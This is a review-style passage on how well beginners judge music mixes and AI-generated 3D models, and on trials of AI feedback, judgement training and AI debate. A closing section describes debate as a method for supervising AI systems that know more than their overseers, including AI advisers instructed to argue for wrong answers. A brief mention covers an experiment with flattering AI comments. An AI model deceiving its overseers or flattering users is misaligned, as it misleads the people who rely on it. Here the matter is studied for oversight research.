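The best evidence on untrained listening comes from tests of loudspeakers. In *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003), Olive had 256 untrained people and a panel of 12 trained listeners rate four loudspeakers on an 11-point scale, using four pieces of music. Olive worked for Harman, which makes audio equipment. The test was double-blind, and a machine moved each speaker into the same position before it played (Olive, *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?*, 2008).

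The untrained groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order as the trained panel, but the panel gave lower ratings and was far more consistent. Olive measured consistency with the F statistic, which compares how much a listener's ratings differ between loudspeakers with how much they vary for the same loudspeaker.

Suppose a trained listener rates speaker A at 7 and then 6, and speaker B at 4 and then 3. A student rates A at 9 and then 8, and B at 8 and then 7. Both prefer A, and both give each speaker one point less the second time. But the trained listener rates A three points above B, while the student rates A only one point higher, so the F value is 18 for the trained listener and 2 for the student.

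In Olive's (2008) *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners*, the trained panel's F values were 3 to 27 times those of the untrained groups. Audio retailers reached 35% of the panel's F value, professional audio reviewers 20%, marketing and sales staff 10%, and college students 4%. The students gave all four loudspeakers high and very similar ratings. The reviewers judged sound for a living but scored lower than the retailers, so listening experience does not replace training.

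A crowd of untrained people can therefore pick the better loudspeaker, but one of them, listening once, may not. In the logic tests, by contrast, graders on average marked down a perfect paper. A person can enjoy clear sound without knowing what makes it clear. A beginner with two versions of a song would do better to ask many people, or to compare the versions many times without knowing which is which.

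Loudspeakers are a simpler case than mixes, because a speaker colours every song in much the same way, whereas a mix can go wrong in dozens of ways. *Automatic music mixing with deep learning and out-of-domain data* (2022) used only professional engineers to rate its mixes, 14 of them with an average of 11.6 years' experience. It describes such tests as too difficult for inexperienced people, but this is a judgement, since the study did not test any. It adds that experienced engineers rarely rate any mix as very good.

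*Understanding Automatic Mixing* (2026) offers mild evidence that less experienced people can judge mixes. Its 26 participants were music enthusiasts and people with production experience, and the test secretly repeated some of the mixes. Of the 19 who finished, 18 rated the repeats consistently enough to stay in the analysis. They were responding consistently to something in the mixes, though it may not have been what an engineer would hear.

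*An empirical approach to the relationship between emotion and music production quality* (Ronan, Reiss and Gunes, 2018) tested whether a better mix makes any difference to ordinary listeners. Student engineers and their professional instructor had made nine mixes of each of ten songs, and other engineers had rated them. Ronan and colleagues played the highest- and lowest-rated mix of each song to ten people with training in critical listening and ten without. They set all the mixes to the same loudness, because people tend to prefer the louder of two mixes.

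The researchers asked people which emotions they felt and which they heard in the music. For emotions felt, the trained listeners' answers differed between the good and bad mixes in 4 of 90 comparisons, and the untrained listeners' in none. With 90 comparisons, four or five would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The result is stronger for emotions heard in the music, where answers differed in 8 of 30 comparisons for the trained listeners and 2 for the untrained. The study suggests that many listeners barely notice mix quality, but with ten people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

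If that is right, the harm from a beginner's poor mix depends on her audience. Friends may enjoy it as much as a good one. That is a relief for a hobbyist, but it also means that their praise, even when sincere, teaches her little about mixing.

### Liking a song and knowing why it fails

Wilson and Fazenda (2016), in *Perception of Audio Quality in Productions of Popular Music*, offer the main evidence against the idea that experts hear quality differently. They played 20-second clips of 63 commercial songs to 22 people, who rated each clip for how much they liked it and for its audio quality. Whether a listener was an expert explained only 0.4% of the variation in quality ratings, while the song explained 20%.

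There are two reasons not to apply this directly to a beginner's mix. The "experts" called themselves that based on earlier listening tests, and were not necessarily engineers. And professionals had finished all the songs, so the clips contained few of the faults beginners make.

Songs' average ratings for liking and quality were almost unrelated. How well people knew a song explained 19% of the variation in liking but only 2% of the variation in quality. Wilson and Fazenda found in *Relationship between hedonic preference and audio quality* that the two ratings can overlap considerably for music people do not know. Familiarity could mislead a producer in particular, because she has heard her song hundreds of times by the time she finishes it and may like it more for that reason alone.

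Listeners also had to choose two words to justify each quality rating. They called low-rated clips distorted, harsh or thin, and high-rated ones clear, punchy or full. Wilson and Fazenda report that experts and non-experts typically chose different words, even though their ratings were similar. So an untrained person may judge quality correctly without being able to describe a fault as an engineer would.

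A beginner can notice a problem in a mix without knowing how to fix it. If she cannot make out the words of her song, she may need to turn up a voice that is too quiet, equalise a guitar that covers the same range, reduce heavy echo that blurs the voice, or compress the voice because the singer drops it at the ends of lines. In that last case, turning up the whole voice would make the loud words too loud. AI can make any of these changes, but she has to know which to ask for, or have a tool that can detect the cause.

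### Did earlier tools remove the fundamentals?

Before AI, drum machines, presets, pitch correction and automatic mastering each made music easier to produce by taking over part of the work, and each shows what a user still had to know. The following account is based on how these tools work, not on tests of how well their users could hear.

A drum machine plays in perfect time, so its user does not need a drummer's physical skill, but she still has to choose a pattern and hear whether it suits the song. Timing became a listening skill, which people who had never played the drums could learn.

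Pitch correction hides poor tuning by moving a singer's notes to the nearest notes of a chosen scale, but the user still has to choose the right scale. If a song is in G major and the user selects C major, the tool will move every F sharp, which belongs in the song, to F or G. The students in the course needed the same knowledge of keys when their chords and voices clashed.

A preset is a stored group of settings, such as those for a compressor. If the preset has a threshold of −18 decibels and the singer's recording never rises above −20, the compressor does nothing. A beginner who hears no difference may conclude that compression doesn't matter.

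Automatic mastering normally works on the finished mix, so it cannot turn down one loud guitar without affecting everything else at the same pitches. Whoever made the mix still has to make the hardest judgements, which are about balance. Fu and colleagues describe automatic mastering as a quick way to get a polished sound for demos and small releases, not as a replacement for a professional.

Earlier tools such as drum machines mostly removed the need for manual skill, but users still had to listen. Generators such as Suno go further, because they also choose the arrangement and the balance. A drum machine user makes dozens of small decisions and hears the effect of each one, while someone who picks one of 50 finished melodies makes a single decision and learns little about why the other 49 were worse. This is a reason to expect people to learn less from generators than from earlier tools,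 but only a study that tested their hearing could confirm it.

Wilson and Fazenda found that songs from the 2000s had lower average quality ratings than songs from the 1980s, mainly because producers had compressed them more to make them loud. The study included few songs from each decade, and people liked the newer songs just as much. The producers were professionals who could presumably hear what they were doing. Powerful tools can therefore lower quality for commercial reasons, even when their users have good ears.

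Producers have differing opinions about easy tools. In interviews for *MixAssist* (Clemens and Marasović, 2025), one producer valued the starting points mastering software provides because they leave more time for creative decisions. Another thought that an AI that only helped people reach the industry standard "might as well just be a preset." Others feared that everyone's music would start to sound the same.

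### An assistant trained on mixing lessons

Clemens and Marasović wanted to build a tool that works more like a teacher than a preset. They recorded seven hour-long sessions in which an amateur mixed a song, thinking aloud, while an experienced producer watched and helped when asked. In one exchange, the producer suggested an equaliser setting for the low frequencies, the amateur asked how drastic the change should be, and the producer explained what suits that style of music.

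The resulting collection has 431 pieces of expert advice, each linked to the music the pair had just heard. Clemens and Marasović left out replies that taught nothing, such as "yeah". They then trained three existing AI models on part of the collection. The best was based on Qwen-Audio, a small model from 2023 that accepts sound as well as text.

Ten music producers compared this model's advice with what the human expert said at the same point. They preferred the AI's advice in 40 of 100 comparisons and the expert's in 33. They thought both were good in 12 and both were bad in 15. The AI did well when an amateur was confused about compression, because it explained the idea while the expert had moved on to the vocals. The experts did better with vague questions, since they knew what the amateur was working on. The comparison slightly favours the AI, because its answers were written and the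 expert's were casual remarks from a live session.

People can prefer advice without knowing whether it is right. One of the researchers checked 100 of the model's replies and found a correct, usable suggestion in 35%, compared with 14% for the same model before training. The trained model's main failing was that its replies often contained nothing specific about the music. Only 41% included a concrete suggestion, so if both figures describe the same replies, about 35 of the 41 suggestions were sound.

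Producers noticed this when they used the assistant on their own tracks for about five minutes. Seven of the ten found the conversation natural, but the assistant told one producer that it had no insight into the track, got another's chords wrong, and advised a third to go for a walk. An expert, by contrast, said the assistant had quickly spotted a habit of boosting the bass too much. The model tested was old and small, and a late-2026 model might detect more.

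A beginner would have trouble telling the good advice from the bad, as with any explanation from AI. But unlike someone reading advice about a business or an illness, she can try the suggestion at once, switch it off, and listen again. She still has to judge which version is better, whereas someone who prints a part can check whether it fits. Olive's results suggest, though, that people can often hear which of two sounds they prefer, even when they could not have found the improvement themselves.

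One producer who tried the assistant wanted it to help "identify technical terms for problems I can't quite identify by name." An assistant that did this well would give untrained listeners what they seem to lack most. This would be complement use, because the amateur would still make every change to the mix herself. Clemens and Marasović tested the quality of the advice and how the assistant felt to use, but not whether its users could later make a better mix without it.

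## Beginners making 3D models with AI: observation and repair tests

Unlike someone who makes a song, a beginner who uses AI to design a phone stand can print it and see whether it holds her phone. But printing can take hours and doesn't show whether a game character will move well, so beginners still judge many models by how they look on a screen.

### What makes a good mesh

Most 3D models are meshes, which are surfaces made of flat faces joined along their edges. A box needs six faces, and a detailed character may have tens of thousands. The fundamentals of modelling are:

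- Form and proportion, which means getting the shape right from every side.
- Topology, which is the layout of the faces across the shape.
- Wall thickness, which affects whether a printed object holds together.
- Preparation for use. Before colouring a model, the modeller unfolds its surface into a flat pattern, like a cardboard box. Before animating a character, she puts a skeleton inside it. Before printing, she makes sure the surface is closed, because the printer's software has to know which side is the inside.

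Topology is the least obvious of these. When a character bends its elbow, rings of four-sided faces around the arm spread apart on the outside of the joint and bunch up on the inside, like the folds of a sleeve. If long, thin triangles cross the joint instead, the skin creases in odd places. *QuadGPT* (2025) adds that four-sided faces make a surface easier to smooth and unfold. *PostMesh* (Kwon, 2026) describes another common fault, a point where ten or more edges meet. Such points pinch the surface when software smooths it and bend badly in animation.

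A good layout also depends on the object. The scoring guide in *TriFlow* (2026) rewards long, thin triangles on machine-like objects but not on organic ones. According to *TopGen* (2026), skilled artists first mark lines on a dense model to show where the structure should run, then have a program rebuild it in regular four-sided faces. The program saves them tedious work, but they still have to judge where the lines should go.

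### Why a model can look right and fail

Kwon's system checks a generated mesh partly by comparing outlines. It divides the area that both outlines cover by the area that either covers. A mug with a sealed top would score a perfect 1 against an open mug, because the two have the same outline from every direction. Kwon therefore also compares depth, the distance from the viewer to the surface, which differs between the two mugs when the viewer looks down at them.

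Printing adds problems of scale that don't show on the screen. A sword blade 6 mm thick suits a warrior 1.8 metres tall, but if the beginner prints him 6 cm tall, the blade will be 0.2 mm thick. A typical home printer lays down plastic in lines about 0.4 mm wide, so the blade will probably come out broken or not at all. Animation has a similar problem, because a badly modelled elbow can look fine in a still picture and go wrong only when the arm bends.

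Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues (2026) point out in *InstructMesh* that 3D generators typically learn from images, which favours models that look right over models that work. A user who judges a model by its looks therefore applies much the same test that the generator has learned to pass.

### Casual users and professionals with the same tools

Gautam, Bhatia and Chilana (2026), in *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts*, watched 26 people use one of two commercial generators, Meshy or Spline. Fourteen were casual users with little or no experience of 3D modelling. The other 12 were professionals, though five were 24 or younger and may not have worked in the field for long. Everyone made a glass-topped table from a written request, a desk lamp from a sketch, and an object of their own.

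Nobody in either group used the tutorials or the help built into the tools. Half of the casual users and 11 of the professionals began by typing a request in their own words, and some casual users asked ChatGPT to write their requests. Casual users' requests averaged 35 words and professionals' averaged 83, because professionals described dimensions and how the parts should join. When the first result was wrong, casual users tended to add adjectives, as if the problem were style. Professionals named a structural fault or gave up on that version.

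Casual users mostly judged a model by whether it looked like the object they wanted, and if it did, they assumed it was ready to print. Professionals looked for holes, thin supports and irregular topology, and none of them thought an unedited model was ready for production. Three professionals tried to repair their models in other software. The other nine took what ideas they could from the AI's version and planned to build their own from scratch.

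### Bad judgement or a different purpose?

In the third task, Gautam and colleagues asked casual users for something simple, fun or useful to print, and professionals for a basic model they might use at work. Some of the difference in standards therefore came from the study's design. A casual user who wants to show a friend an idea only needs a model that resembles it. One casual user said her model was "good enough so I could convey my idea", though she could see that it was not quite what she had asked for.

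Both tools charge credits for each attempt, and half of the participants had just enough for two tries at each task. In the first task, they averaged 2.3 attempts, compared with 4.4 for people with unlimited credits. The limit itself explains much of that gap, but some people also saved credits for later by accepting models they knew were imperfect.

Casual users could still make mistakes that mattered for their own purpose, though. In the third task that purpose was printing, and they assumed that a model would print because it looked right. They may have been correct about a solid cupcake but wrong about a lamp with a thin arm. The sessions included no printing, so the study cannot show how often they were wrong.

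The professionals may have made the opposite mistake. Some stopped early because they assumed the tool could do no better, and Gautam and colleagues note that such assumptions may underestimate the tool. A professional who rebuilds a background object that players will see for two seconds may also be setting too high a standard.

Buyers appear to agree with the professionals about these models. CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models, reported that AI had made one in six models uploaded to its site. Fortune (2026) reports that these models made up 2.6% of sales and earned $1 of every $90 in revenue between June 2025 and May 2026. In a survey described in 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*, only 4% of people who buy models for printing said AI works well. The sales figures probably overstate the difference in quality, because new uploads compete with a catalogue of more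 than two million models, and some buyers may object to AI on principle.

### What novices can find when they look

Faruqi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that beginners can judge AI's 3D models. To find out what goes wrong, they first gave Trellis, a generator from 2024, one picture of each of 120 popular designs from Thingiverse, a site where people share objects to print. Two experts compared each generated model with the original and found more than one type of flaw in 94 of the 120 (78.3%).

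| Flaw | Example | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous parts | Stray bumps or floating pieces | 65.8% |
| Missing openings | A mug with a sealed top | 48.6% |
| Hollowing errors | A solid part that is hollow, or the reverse | 36.9% |
| Fused or duplicated features | Two handles merged into one lump | 27% |
| Wall thickness | Walls too thin or uneven | 20.7% |
| Fused joints | A hinge that cannot turn | 13.5% |
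| Broken or missing bridges | A gap where two parts should join | 10.8% |
| Topological errors | Tears in the surface | 9.9% |
| Truncated features | A leg that stops short | 9.9% |

The shares fit a total of 111 models better than 120, and the paper does not explain the difference. Trellis had a view of only one side of each object and had to infer the rest. A newer generator, or one given several views, would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

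Twelve university students from non-technical subjects, with no experience of 3D modelling or digital fabrication, then looked over five of the flawed models. They found 90.4% of the flaws. This makes sense for many of the types in the table, which take only everyday knowledge to spot, such as knowing that a mug needs an opening. The students could judge the models before they had the skill to make them, as listeners can rank loudspeakers without knowing how to build one.

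The students then repaired the models with a tool called InstructMesh. The user paints over the faulty area and describes the change, for example "make a hole". GPT-4 matches the request to one of a few fixed operations, such as trimming, filling or thickening. The tool previews additions in green and removals in red. If the user agrees, the tool changes a coarse block version of the object, and Trellis generates a new mesh from it. The students had up to ten minutes per model, and an expert judged that they had repaired 140 of 156 flaws (89.7%).

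InstructMesh did the modelling in these repairs. A student could open a mug's lid without knowing how the faces around the rim should run, so the result shows what students can do with the tool rather than their unaided skill. Faruqi and colleagues did not compare InstructMesh with asking the generator again or repairing the mesh by hand.

### Did the novices know when a repair had worked?

Faruqi and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' judgments of their repairs and the expert's. The students and the expert disagreed in only 11 of 156 cases, and each time the student thought a flaw was fixed when the expert did not.

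Most of this agreement comes from repairs that worked, which the students rightly accepted. Only 16 repairs failed, and the students caught five of them (31%), not far from the 20% caught by the hypothetical novice in the worked example. Sixteen failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that people who can see a fault in a model may still struggle to tell whether they have fixed it.

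An object also usually needs all of its flaws fixed to work. The 12 students repaired five models each, 60 in total. If the 16 remaining flaws were in 16 different models, about a quarter of the models still had a fault.

### Visible and hidden flaws

Faruqi and colleagues set out to test only flaws visible on a screen. They say that other flaws, such as walls that are too thin inside or parts that do not quite fit together, may appear only when the user prepares the file for printing or after a print fails. Hollowing errors and wall thickness problems were common in the set of 120, and some of those would be invisible from outside.

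Faruqi and colleagues found an average of 2.4 flaws per model. Suppose that 70% of flaws are visible, and that a beginner finds 90% of those and none of the hidden ones. She would find 63% of the flaws and miss about 0.9 per model. Most of the flaws she misses would be hidden, so practice at looking would not help her much.

InstructMesh has a similar limit. Its coarse version of the object is 64 blocks across, so on a mug 100 mm wide each block is about 1.6 mm. Even a user who knew that a wall was half a millimetre too thin could not use the tool to correct it.

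Among the visible flaws, tears and gaps in the surface were the hardest to find. Students found significantly more of the missing openings, stray parts and truncated features. Yet tears were the quickest to repair, at about a minute and a half each, compared with three minutes for truncated features. A program can easily find a tear, because an edge there belongs to only one face, but it cannot detect that a mug is missing its opening without information about what a mug is for.

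The two studies differ on how well beginners judge 3D models, partly because they gave participants different tasks. Gautam and colleagues let casual users work as they liked, and few inspected their models closely. Faruqi and colleagues asked people to look for flaws. Beginners may be much better at finding faults than at remembering to look for them. But every model in the repair study was flawed, so it does not show whether people who habitually look for faults would also reject sound models.

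### Which fundamentals automatic tools can replace

Software now does much of the topology work. Autodesk's *Flow Retopology for Maya 1.3* describes a tool, now included with its 3D program Maya, that rebuilds messy meshes on remote computers. Kwon's PostMesh, from November 2026, turns a dense model into a compact one in about 2.5 seconds, while the slower systems in its tests took from 27 seconds to nearly eight minutes. It removed many needle-like triangles, but its meshes had more loose fragments than those from most of the slower systems.

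A program can judge part of this work. Kwon's PostMesh learned without examples made by artists, by generating 16 versions of a mesh at a time and scoring them with fixed rules, such as the share of faces that form regular strips and the share of surface taken up by thin triangles. In *Mesh-Pro*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly gave their system no reward for a mesh with too many broken faces. But these scores measure the layout of the faces, so a character with a good score could still bend badly.

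In a thread on the forum Polycount, *How are you actually handling AI-generated mesh cleanup before engine handoff?*, one working artist writes that models from Meshy and Tripo have reasonably usable topology for props and background objects, but that checking, rebuilding and exporting 30 of them still takes half a day, or about eight minutes each. The artist also asked whether anyone had automated this work with acceptable results for characters that have to bend, and nobody in the thread said they had. Autodesk still recommends doing this work by hand for complex models, especially animated ones.

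Companies are trying to change that. GamesBeat (2026) reports that Meshy now offers an agent that can prepare a model's topology and rig and animate characters, but it reports no tests of the results. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, claims less for its own generator and describes the output as placeholder objects that do not need moving parts.

Another artist in the Polycount thread had ChatGPT write a script that added detail to an old mesh. He had to explain repeatedly what was wrong, and the job took at least twice as long as doing it himself, but the next similar job was almost instant. He could explain the faults because he knew how to do the work. A beginner would have found that harder.

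A beginner who only wants static props for a game can probably skip most of the work of laying out faces by hand, though she still has to know what the object should look like and do. For characters, she still needs topology. Props are good practice for characters because mistakes matter less, so beginners who let AI make their props may reach characters with little experience of laying out faces. This would be a small-scale example of what Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop, but none of these sources tests whether it happens.

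### In the classroom

Shyu and Tasir (2026), in *Generative AI in Project-Based 3D Modeling*, studied 19 students on a 3D animation course in Malaysia. Eight others refused to take part because they opposed using AI in creative work. The 19 participants built a small decorative scene without AI and then another with it. The second time, their average creativity score for the modelling stage rose from 57 to 74, and that stage took 20 days instead of 45.

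AI probably explains little of the time saved. Of the 13 students who reported how they used it, ten had used it for ideas and concept art and only one for modelling. Having a clear picture to work from may have helped, but the students had also just built one scene and were likely to be faster at the next. The study had no comparison group that built two scenes without AI.

Some of the students judged the AI's pictures well. One noticed that some buildings could not have supported their own weight and said it was hard to turn them into something stable. Two experienced artists whom Shyu and Tasir interviewed were less optimistic about beginners. One thought AI tools would confuse students who did not know which elements to take from the pictures. *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education* (2026) makes a related point about architecture students,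 who have to decide when a generated model is good enough for exploring an idea and when they need to model the building themselves.

### What printing can teach

A failed print often shows where the problem is. If a coat hook snaps at its narrowest point, a beginner can guess that it needs to be thicker there. She can also find some faults before printing, because the software that divides a model into layers for the printer often leaves out parts that are too thin. Other failures are harder to diagnose. A print could warp because of the model, the printer's settings or the plastic.

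There is little evidence on how much people learn this way. *Improving Spatial Reasoning in CAD and BIM Education through 3D Printing Integration* (Na and Zhao, 2026) compared two years of a construction drawing course at the University of Delaware that did not involve AI. The 21 students in the first year worked only on screens, while the 25 in the second also handled printed models and printed a house of their own design. The second group said the models made spacing and scale easier to understand. But learners are poor judges of their own learning, as the experiments on practice showed, and Na and Zhao did not test the students' skills after the house project. The ordinary coursework could not have shown much improvement either, because the first group already averaged more than 19 out of 20 on the drawing exercises.

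## Trials of tools and training that supply the missing judgement

A beginner who 3D-prints a part learns whether it fits without having to judge it. Researchers have tried to give learners similar help with work that has no such test. Some have an AI comment on the learner's drafts, some train people to judge, and some let other people or programs do the judging. If weak judgement holds learners back, those who get this help should do better than others using the same AI.

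### Comments on a draft, or a finished draft

Learners can usually judge an AI's comment on their own writing more easily than a whole draft the AI has written for them. A novice may not notice that her advertisement never mentions the price, but she can check once an AI points it out.

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements with or without a language model from ChatGPT's first years. Some wrote alone, some used the model as a "ghostwriter" that drafted the ad, and some used it as a "sounding board" that commented on their own draft. Chen and Chan then ran the ads on social media and counted the clicks.

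Non-experts who got comments wrote better ads and caught up with the experts. Their ads were also closer in content to the experts', and *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) suggests this is because the comments led them to marketing techniques they would not have found alone. Ghostwritten drafts brought no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, meaning that people stay close to the draft they start from.

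The result for ghostwriting may be out of date, because anchoring on a draft does less harm when the draft is good, and AI drafts have improved since the study. Chen and Chan also measured only the ads, so the non-experts may have been no better at writing ads on their own afterwards.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested people afterwards. In an introductory economics course at an American university, 354 students wrote essays, received comments from teaching assistants, and revised. For a randomly chosen half of the students, an AI suggested comments on the first essay that the assistants could use, edit or ignore. The two halves swapped for the second essay. Suppose a student writing about a tax on water discusses only what consumers pay, but the instructors' marking guide requires her to explain that consumers and producers share the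 burden. The AI detects the gap and suggests that the assistant ask her who bears the tax, leaving her to work out the answer.

The students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote revisions that were 0.50 SD better, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The two groups did equally well on a test after the revision, so the AI suggestions improved the essays without measurably improving what the students knew. Both groups had comments from a trained assistant, and those comments may still have taught them something. The method also relied on a detailed marking guide and a human check of every comment, which a learner working at home would not have.

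A trial of a visual design tool showed the same pattern. In *VizCrit* (2026), people who got solution-centred feedback left fewer flaws in their designs than people who got textbook-style feedback, but the two groups improved equally on a test of design knowledge.

It is also unclear how much the content of the comments matters. In a writing experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised a text after receiving either objective or flattering comments from an AI. Those who got objective comments added about 15 words on average, and those who got mildly flattering ones added about seven. Scores on a five-point scale rose by roughly 0.3 points overall, with no detectable difference between the versions. Perhaps the writers made little use of the criticism. They might also have improved just by rereading their text, but this comparison had no group without comments to test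 that.

### When the finished draft taught more than practice

The largest experiments on whether AI should leave the writing to the learner contradict the rule that these trials seem to support. Under that rule, AI should only comment or give hints, as the tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial did. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught people five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy for the reader to respond. In one experiment, they then randomly assigned 2,238 participants to practise on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool, to practise on it alone, or not to practise. The tool, from 2024, immediately rewrote the letter according to the same principles. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

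People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD, despite typing only about a quarter as much while practising. The gap was just as large a day later, when those who had practised alone did no better than those who had not practised at all. The argument about learners predicts this lack of benefit from practice without outside judgement.

In a second experiment, with 2,997 people, the tool also did better than 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience and who revised and commented on people's practice letters. People who had used the AI later scored 0.20 SD higher than those the editors had helped. A third experiment suggested that the benefit came from seeing the rewritten letter, because people who only looked at one, with no further practice, improved as much as people who had used the tool.

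An example of good work can therefore teach as well as comments do, at least when the learner already knows what makes it good. The lesson gave participants the standard and the AI showed them how to meet it, which is close to what Sadler recommended. Cover letters also suit this method, because someone who has seen a rambling letter cut to half its length can do the same to the next one, whereas a student who copies the answer to one equation cannot use it to solve another.

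The lesson, the tool and the scoring in these experiments all used the same five principles, so part of the gain was probably skill at following them, which an employer may not care about. When other people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, they picked letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. There was no difference between the AI group and the people whom the editors had helped. Nobody tested the participants more than a day later, or on any other kind of writing.

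### Training people to judge

A more direct remedy is to have learners practise evaluating work, with someone to correct them. Ten minutes of teaching helped people judge their own answers to Kruger and Dunning's card puzzle, though it also taught them how to solve it.

Practice in comparing pairs of work is easy to organise. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which was which. A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after each pair, while the rest saw no answers until the end. Participants began with wrong ideas about AI text, such as how rigid its style would be. Those who saw the answers after each pair learned to tell the texts apart and to recognise better when they could not.

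Knowing who wrote a text is different from knowing whether it is good, but the method could be tried on quality wherever experts have already rated the work. A beginner could listen to two mixes of the same song from the study of mixing and emotion, choose the better one, and immediately see which the engineers had rated higher. To find out whether this helped, researchers would have to test her on songs she had not heard, and then on a mix of her own.

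Students can also learn by marking each other's work. *Peer assessment enhances student learning* (2014) reports a randomised trial in a large statistics course, with 148 students in one term and 239 in the next. Each student marked classmates' homework in some units, and in others marked nobody's and had their own marked by an instructor. Students were assigned to one of four random orders, so the researchers could compare each student's learning under both arrangements. They concluded that marking improved learning. But markers also see how several other people solved the same problem, and they might have learned as much by reading those answers without judging them. The exams tested statistics, so the trial cannot show whether students became better markers.

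Finding planted errors comes closest to what a person does when checking AI. SLW's *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path* describes a simulator that the patent law firm built to fill the gap Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. In one part, trainees get AI-generated work with planted flaws, along with the source documents, and have to find what is wrong. One of the firm's lawyers says that reviewing an AI's draft well "is harder than writing one from scratch."

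This is only a proposal so far. SLW's article, which is partly aimed at recruits, gives no results. Autor and colleagues have used a suitable test, in which patent lawyers had to correct an error-filled draft without AI. A firm could randomly assign some trainees to the simulator and, a few months later, compare how well they and the other trainees corrected such a draft.

The drill would have to include sound drafts too, since a trainee who knows that every draft has a flaw gets no practice at accepting good work. The size of the errors also matters. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. Trainees who practise only on glaring mistakes may come to think that they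 catch most errors.

### AI answers that experts prefer

An AI can also stand in for the teacher. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools to write questions like those first-year students ask after class. They picked 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others, spending about three minutes on each and without looking anything up. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 in August 2025. The professors then saw 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student.

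When evaluators compared an AI's answer with a professor's, they chose the AI's about 75% of the time. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning, and the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to nearly 40%. The AI did well even on hypothetical cases and policy questions, where two opposite answers can both be good.

The judges were experts, so the study shows that good advice is available, but not that a student would recognise it. She may not need to, because even if she trusts all of the AI's answers, a professor would call about 1 in 28 of them harmful, compared with 1 in 8 answers from a professor in a hurry.

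Real students might get worse answers from the AI, because professors wrote the questions that Salinas and colleagues used. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people left out details they did not know mattered, and the AI gave worse answers. A student who misunderstands a case may similarly ask about the wrong part of it. The AI kept its lead on the questions from Salinas and colleagues that rested on a misunderstanding, but whoever wrote those questions knew what the misunderstanding was.

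The study also did not measure learning. The professors tended to prefer longer answers, and they less often chose answers that asked the student questions or led her through the problem in steps. The answers professors prefer may therefore differ from the ones that teach most. Julian Nyarko, who led the work, says in Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that how to use such tools to improve learning "is still an open question." The sample was small and selective, since 16 of the 60 professors invited took part.

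Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank newer models without taking more of the professors' time, so they had another AI, Llama-4 Maverick, choose between answers. It matched the majority of the professors about as well as the professor who agreed with the majority most. At least in first-year contract law, then, an AI could pick the better of two answers for a student nearly as well as an expert would. The automated judge of freelance projects was much less reliable.

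AI is also getting better at finding specific faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so the systems' misses overlap less than Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI checking AI suggests. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are also the faults that ssikira thinks people find hardest to see.

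Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter as much to a beginner as the errors a tool finds. Suppose a paper has ten errors, and a tool flags seven of them along with 13 passages that are fine. An expert can quickly discard the 13, but a beginner has to work out which seven flags are real, and if she "corrects" all 20, she may make the paper worse. Using more tools would find more errors but also give her more flags to sort.

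### Two AIs arguing before a non-expert

A person who cannot judge one AI's answer may still be able to judge an argument between two AIs. Researchers developed this method, called debate, to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and a learner using a chatbot is in much the same position. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers and point out each other's mistakes, and a less informed person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they tell to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which.

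*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Versions of GPT-4-Turbo that had read the stories debated the answers and could quote from the text, and a program marked each quotation that matched it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to argue over claims about COVID-19. The study recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream views on the disease and half of whom were sceptical.

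Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Trial | Right answers before or without debate | After debate | Before or without adviser | After one adviser |
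|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

A guess would be right half the time in each trial, so Carro and colleagues' judges finished only slightly better than chance. They had started below chance because so many of them began with a false belief.

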